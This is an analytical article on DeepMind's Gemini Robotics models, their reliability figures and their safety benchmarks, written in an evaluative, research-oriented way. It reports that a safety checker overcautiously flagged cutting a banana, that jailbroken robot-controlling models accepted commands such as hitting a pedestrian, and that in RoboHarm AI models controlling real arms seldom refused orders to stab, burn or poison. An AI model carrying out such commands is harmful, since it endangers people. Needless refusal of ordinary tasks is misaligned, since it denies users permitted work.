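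The team was more cautious about hands. In July DeepMind called multi-finger manipulation challenging, in the caption that eesel AI quotes, and Parada wrote that the team was still working towards human-level dexterity. A person shown how to use an unfamiliar dustpan needs perhaps one try, whereas the SharpaWave hand failed two times out of three after far more training.

"Intelligence layer" is the better supported of the two phrases. By July, DeepMind's models had controlled a humanoid, several makes of two-armed robot and, through Boston Dynamics' software, a four-legged one, though "every robot" is still an ambition. Nobody has proposed a test for physical AGI, but a model that picks things up from the floor less than half the time is not close to it by any reasonable definition.

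### How Gemini 4 Argon helps

Rao's October post, Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, is about a general-purpose Gemini model that can do some of the work of a robotics researcher. Argon scored 87% on ERQA, DeepMind's test of physical reasoning, where ER 1.5 had scored 54.8% a year earlier. It is useful before and after a robot attempts a task:

1. Argon receives images from a robot's cameras and builds a simulated copy of the scene, calibrated so that objects behave as they do in reality. It can also work from video filmed from a person's point of view, or from a sketch on paper.
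2. The robot practises in the simulation, where a dropped object costs nothing and nobody has to reset the scene.
3. After attempts on a real robot, Argon reviews the recordings. It labels what happened and estimates how close the robot was to finishing at each moment, so that researchers can find where an attempt went wrong.
4. The labels and the simulated practice go into the next round of training.

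Rao gives the example of a Spot robot learning to use a pedal bin. Argon built a copy of the bin, with moving parts, in the MuJoCo simulator. By practicing in the simulation, Spot learned to step on the pedal and throw away soda cans. In 2020, Rao had worked on a different part of simulation, making the images realistic enough to train robots.

Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that DeepMind used Argon to generate training data from real scenes and analyse failures while developing its next VLA. It is hard to tell how much of that model's improvement is due to Argon, because the examples in Rao's post show what Argon can do but don't compare robots trained with and without its help.

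### Gemini Robotics 2.5

That VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed on 10 November. The team tested it on more than 200 real-world tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid, according to 宋's (2026) article in the Chinese newspaper 科创板日报, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. These tasks are far more varied than the ten or so basic ones in the March 2025 benchmark.

Gasgoo reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over previous models and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. At those speeds, a job that used to take a minute would take 46 to 50 seconds. 宋 reports that success rates rose by up to 100% on some tasks and that speed rose by up to 30%.

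The increases in success are almost certainly relative, because an increase of 100 percentage points would mean going from a 0% success rate to 100%. A relative increase of 100% means that the success rate doubled, for instance from 40% to 80%. The range also cannot apply to every task. A 92% success rate cannot rise by 30%, either in relative terms or in percentage points, so the figures probably describe groups of tasks or the tasks that improved most.

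If Gemini Robotics 2 was the baseline, the best case would be a doubling of the July success rates, from 32% to 64% for the dustpan, 36% to 72% for the light bulb, 40% to 80% for the ziplock bag and 44% to 88% for the trash bag. That would be remarkable progress for three and a half months, but the robot would still fail to seal one ziplock bag in five, a failure rate few adults would have. DeepMind's product page for 2.5 now advertises "human-level dexterity", which the team was still working towards in July. DeepMind would need to compare the robots with people doing the same tasks to support that claim, and the reported results include no such comparison.

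### Sorting brackets for Mercedes-Benz

The most practical test of Gemini Robotics 2.5 took place on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Metal brackets arrived loose in a bin, and Apollo 2 had to pick out the right ones and place them in a container in the order the line would need them. The ER model kept track of the whole job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

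This result is much better than any DeepMind had previously reported for industrial work. In early 2025 the Franka arms averaged 63% on jobs such as fitting a drive belt. Sorting brackets is probably easier than fitting a belt, but Apollo 2 sorted them with humanoid hands on a real production line.

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved performance considerably and that performance dropped little in the move to the real line, 宋 reports. Robots often do worse outside the laboratory, as SayCan did in a real kitchen. The 96% is for a model trained for this particular job, so a factory with different parts would probably need some weeks of preparation too.

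According to 宋, the companies did not publish how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it involved or how quickly the robot worked. The reports also leave out how often a person had to step in. Any of these details could change what the result means. A robot that gets 24 of 25 brackets right has a 96% success rate, but with so few attempts its true rate could be as low as 80%. If it got 960 out of 1,000 right, its true rate would be very unlikely to be below 94%. A robot that takes three times as long as a worker might not be useful at any success rate.

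It also isn't clear whether the 96% applies to each bracket or to each full container of ten. If it applies to each bracket, the robot would fail on about 40 brackets per 1,000 and get a whole container right only about two times in three. If it applies to each container, the robot would fail on only about four brackets per 1,000.

Even the better figure may not be enough for a production line. O’Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, argues that the number of skills a robot has matters less to factories than whether it can repeat one of them thousands of times without an unhandled error. A dropped bracket can stop a station and hold up everything behind it. This view may be too pessimistic for this job, because a robot that fills containers ahead of time can pick up a dropped bracket and try again if it notices the drop. A bracket in the wrong place would be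 worse, since a worker might fit it to a car.

Rao has called the way to reliable robots a "steep road", according to Ars Technica. At its current success rate of 96% per pick, the robot has less than a 2% chance of completing 100 picks without a failure. To have an even chance of completing 1,000, it would need to succeed about 99.93% of the time, failing roughly one-sixtieth as often as it does now.

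## Safety claims, safety tests and who was given access

When Parada launched the first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, she described a "layered" approach to safety, meant to prevent harm from a robot's mistakes and from harmful tasks it carries out successfully. The lowest layer is conventional engineering, which avoids collisions, limits the force of contact and keeps a moving robot from falling over. Above it, the ER model evaluates whether an action is safe in the circumstances. DeepMind had also developed a "robot constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English for a model to check actions against, and a method for deriving the rules from data.

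The upper layers deal with semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that a robot has to understand the situation to recognize, such as serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A force limit can make a bump less painful, but it can't prevent this kind of harm.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but an accident happens only if a hazard gets through all of them. The layers work best together when they fail for different reasons. A force limiter and a language model probably do, but two Gemini models checking each other's work may well make the same mistake.

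### A knife, a banana and a hand

The constitution comes from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), whose five authors include Vikas Sindhwani of Parada's team. In a live demonstration, they had a Gemini model monitor a person's table over a video call and check instructions against a constitution. The person asked to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the chopping board. When the tool was a knife and the board held a banana, the model estimated a 0% chance of a violation. When the board held a hand, it estimated 92%, cited a rule against harming living things and suggested removing the hand.

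The model was only giving advice. On a robot with all the layers in place, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The ER model receives the request and the camera images, and works out that the tool is a knife and the target is a hand. It should refuse at this point.
2. If it doesn't, perhaps because the user has disguised the request, a second model checks the planned action against the constitution and blocks it.
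3. If that fails too, the VLA starts to output movements. The robot's low-level controller limits their force and may stop the arm if it detects a person in the way.

The third step is the weakest protection here, because a force that is harmless from a blunt gripper can cut a finger when the gripper holds a knife, so most of the safety has to come from the two language models. The second was largely a proposal in 2025. Sermanet and colleagues sketched an independent "safety brain" that would operate between the main model and the robot's body, but they built only the part that checks instructions. They also wrote that their constitutions were for research, not for uses that need a safety guarantee.

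The checker was also sometimes too cautious. In one case it flagged cutting a banana as a problem, on the grounds that bananas are fragile. This is a safety problem too, because people tend to switch off safeguards they find annoying.

### The original ASIMOV benchmark

The same researchers released the first ASIMOV benchmark, named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Most of its questions describe a situation, sometimes with a picture, and ask whether an instruction is undesirable. In one, a school custodian has just mopped the hallway and is about to leave without putting up warning signs. The researchers based many questions on American hospital records of injuries. For others, they took photographs of homes and offices and had an image generator add something that made the scene dangerous, such as a small child or a chainsaw. A third group of questions covers ethical dilemmas,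 including the thought experiment about an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible.

Nearly all of the dataset's roughly 2.9 million instructions are for training. The researchers used the validation set for scoring. It has 2,273 instructions, about half of them labelled by people. On the injury questions, where guessing would get about half right, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 89.7% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 90.6%, a difference of three questions at most.

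To make a constitution, a model wrote rules, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being, that would have prevented the bad outcomes in the training scenes. It then merged the rules into a shorter list. In some versions it also looked for cases where a rule would backfire, and amended the rule. This process produced an exception for life-saving surgery when applied to Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human.

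The researchers tested 339 constitutions, each under two conditions. In the first, the model behaved normally. In the second, they told it to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution, to imitate a model that someone had corrupted. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
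| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a headline result of 84.3%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the swapped condition, and in normal use the best constitution on that measure added only about four points. Even that gain may be overstated, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The winning constitution is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, which is a lot for a robot to process before it acts. The 32-rule version did almost as well at a twenty-fourth of the length.

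So the rules seem most useful as a safeguard against a model that has gone wrong. A smaller test supports this. Other researchers had already jailbroken models that control robots, which means they worded requests cleverly to get the models to ignore their safety rules. Sermanet and colleagues took seven of the resulting driving commands, such as one to hit a pedestrian, and had a second Gemini model check them. With no constitution or special prompting, it judged five of the seven correctly. It judged all seven correctly with certain constitutions, or when the prompt asked it to reason first and reminded it that the situation was real. With only seven cases, the test shows little more than that a second check is worth having.

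DeepMind also trained the first Gemini Robotics-ER on ASIMOV questions. The model then did about as well on them as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Gemini Robotics* fairly describes this result as "some initial assurances". It suggests that turning Gemini into a robotics model had not damaged its judgement, but the benchmark tests answers to questions about actions and doesn't measure a robot's behaviour.

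### ASIMOV-2.0 and danger on video

The second version, from September 2025, is closer to what a robot has to deal with. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, turned injury reports and operating limits into realistic images and videos of situations becoming unsafe. The benchmark has three parts:

- **Injury** asks whether a model understands what could go wrong in a scene and how badly someone could be hurt.
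- **Constraints** gives the model limits for a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use, and asks it to keep to them.
- **Video** asks whether it can recognise a danger as it develops, and when somebody would have to step in.

In DeepMind's example of the video task, a child is playing near an electrical outlet. The model identifies the risk of a shock and puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds into the clip, so a robot would have to work this out sooner to help.

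The constraints part gave the worst results. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, every leading model broke the limits at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, the physics and the picture together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. This is worrying for the layered approach because a factory would want to give a robot this kind of rule. Jindal and colleagues then trained models to reason explicitly about the limits and got the best results so far on following them.

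Two other weaknesses are harder to train away. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* reports that the models did worse with images and video than with text, and that smaller or faster models usually did worse than large, slow ones. A robot depends on its cameras and often has to react quickly, so it is likely to have both problems.

### Looking for accidents in generated video

Researchers can safely ask a model about a danger, but testing whether a robot will cause one may put people at risk, for example if the test involves a real child and a real knife. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* mentions that the team was developing automated red-teaming, in which software searches for situations that make a model misbehave.

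*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, which the team released in December 2025, describes a way to test robots for unsafe behaviour in generated video. The researchers adapted Veo, Google's video generator, to take a robot's camera images and planned movements and generate video of what would happen next. The VLA receives the generated images as if they came from real cameras and outputs its next movements, and the cycle repeats. By editing the first image, the researchers can change the background or put something dangerous on the table, then watch for unsafe behaviour without physical risk.

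To test the simulator's predictions, the researchers ran more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, with eight versions of the model and five tasks. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would do better and which kinds of change would hurt them most. That makes it useful for choosing between models and finding problems to investigate. Its rankings are weaker evidence that a model is safe, because they don't show how often accidents happen. Generated video can also get the physics wrong, for instance by showing a glass surviving a knock that would break a real one.

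### Asking for help, and stopping for people

By July 2026, AI agents that worked only on computers had caused trouble by doing things nobody had asked for. Parada responded that the safety question is "even more pressing" for robots, because people will put them in many more situations and "there's a lot of uncertainty that will show up".

ASIMOV-Agentic, which DeepMind introduced that month, tests how a model handles this uncertainty. Parada says it measures, for example, whether the ER model refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. A tool call is a request to another piece of software, which for a robot may mean starting a movement. The new benchmark is a useful addition because the first two ASIMOV benchmarks were mostly about recognising danger, and a robot that can't tell whether a bottle contains water or bleach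 doesn't have to guess if it knows to ask.

Parada's launch post gives no scores for the new benchmark and refers readers to a separate safety report. It calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 DeepMind's "safest robotics model to date" on following safety constraints and noticing people nearby. The ER 2 model card from Google DeepMind (2026) also reports significant gains in both. According to the card, ER 2 complies with Google's general rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the improvement is in physical safety.

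ER 2 can now stop a humanoid when someone comes too close and let it continue once the person has moved away, according to Hansen and Xu. Parada points out that standards for robots working beside people require this kind of stop.

DeepMind's safety page says that stopping for people is part of its research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The page discusses Gemini Robotics 1.5 and may be older than ER 2. A better benchmark score doesn't make a system safety-rated, because a rating depends on evidence about how often the whole safety function fails, including its sensors, software and brakes. Under IEC 61508, one of the standards that Jindal and colleagues hope AI systems will eventually meet, even the lowest level for a function in continuous use allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. Benchmarks that report percentages of questions don't measure that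 failure rate.

A factory should therefore treat ER 2's stopping as an extra safeguard and keep the fence, laser scanner or other certified system it would have used anyway. *ARC* similarly describes ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but insufficient, because passing it doesn't certify a complete system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. This gap is real, though pointing it out also supports the case for the additional layers that *ARC* proposes.

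In November, Parada presented Gemini Robotics 2.5 as safer, more dexterous and more reliable. DeepMind reported that safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. These results are among the most relevant in the series because they come from the VLA and concern how the robot moves, not only a model's knowledge of danger. If the increases are relative, like the other figures for 2.5, the starting rates are needed to tell how safe the robot now is.

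### The 99.5% figure

DeepMind released a fourth benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, on the same day as Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to 凤凰网, it consists of hundreds of prompts that disguise an unsafe request as a routine one, across dozens of types of situations. DeepMind also reported a jailbreak resistance of 99.5%, compared with 82% for ER 2.

The 99.5% score belongs to Gemini 4 Argon, the general-purpose model that Rao described in October, though some reports credited it to Gemini Robotics 2.5. 凤凰网 states explicitly that the score is Argon's, not the new robotics model's, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) also credits Argon.

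凤凰网 presents the number as an ASIMOV-Jailbreak result, while EconoTimes writes that DeepMind did not identify it as one. 凤凰网 is probably right, since DeepMind announced the benchmark and the scores together and both concern jailbreaks in robotics, but this isn't settled.

Whichever test it was, the difference between the models is large. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time against ER 2 and 0.5% of the time against Argon. If each attempt were independent and as likely to work as the average one in the test, someone who tried ten different attacks would have about an 86% chance of getting at least one past ER 2 and a 5% chance with Argon. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably do better.

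For a company using the robotics models today, ER 2's 82% is probably more relevant than Argon's score, because an ER model, not Argon, directs the robot. Argon's score is good evidence that a future ER model could be much harder to trick.

### What RoboHarm adds

The ASIMOV benchmarks are DeepMind's own. An outside test that September, Robocurve's RoboHarm benchmark, had more alarming results. Robocurve gave three AI models control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly told them to do five dangerous things. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

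If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each of the three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2) attempted each task 20 times. In that case, one model refused one task every time, and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials. A robot that accepts a dangerous order may still fail to carry it out, for example by dropping a knife. But clumsiness is a poor safeguard, and DeepMind and its competitors are working hard to eliminate it.

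Robocurve did not test a Gemini model, so its results don't establish that DeepMind's robots would behave the same way. DeepMind trains and tests the Gemini Robotics ER model for refusing unsafe actions, so it might do considerably better. RoboHarm does show why question-and-answer scores are not enough. In early 2025, GPT-4 Turbo answered about 90% of ASIMOV's injury questions correctly. Its far more capable successor could almost certainly identify stabbing as harmful, but it did not reliably refuse when it was controlling a robot arm.

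Popular AI concludes that refusals help but are a weak physical safety boundary, and that the machine itself needs limits. DeepMind's layered approach is based on the same idea. The obvious next step would be to run RoboHarm on a robot using Gemini Robotics 2.5 with all of DeepMind's safety layers switched on, but Robocurve would need DeepMind's permission to use the model.

### Who can use the models

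DeepMind has given much wider access to its ER models than to its VLAs. In March 2025, even Gemini Robotics-ER was available only to trusted testers, outside organisations DeepMind had selected. Parada named four: Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools. By June, other developers could join a waiting list for the ER tester programme, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence*.

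In September 2025, Google DeepMind made ER 1.5 available to developers through Google AI Studio, Google's website for building with Gemini, but kept the 1.5 VLA for select partners (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, ER 1.5 was the first Gemini Robotics model that Google released broadly. In July 2026, DeepMind likewise put ER 2 on AI Studio and reserved both new VLAs, including the on-device one, for early-access partners. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 is also for partners only and that DeepMind has not announced whether or when it will open the model to the public.

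DeepMind has not given a detailed safety argument for restricting access. The closest it has come is a note beside its waiting list, where it warns applicants that it hasn't tested the models on every make of robot and that they are responsible for safe use. The concern is reasonable, because a motor command that is harmless on a small tabletop arm could be dangerous on a full-size humanoid. With a short list of partners, DeepMind can check each robot and hear about accidents quickly.

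The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because an ER model can also direct a robot when connected to a controller, and anyone can try that with ER 2. In RoboHarm, general-purpose models controlled real arms. Keeping the VLAs private makes skilled misuse harder, but it doesn't keep AI models away from robots. DeepMind may also have ordinary commercial reasons for working with a few partners, who supply it with hardware and data.

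Outsiders can check only part of the system. They can run the published ASIMOV questions on ER 2 and try to jailbreak it, but unless they are partners, they can't measure how often 2.5 moves dangerously near a person or test whether its layers work together. The four testers that DeepMind named in 2025 all make robots, so they have good reasons to care about safety but also a commercial interest in the models doing well.

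DeepMind could fix this without a general release by giving a few independent laboratories access to 2.5 on a robot it has already tested, such as Apollo 2, and letting them publish whatever they find. Its concern about unfamiliar robots would not apply, and the laboratories could check the 33% and 43% improvements.
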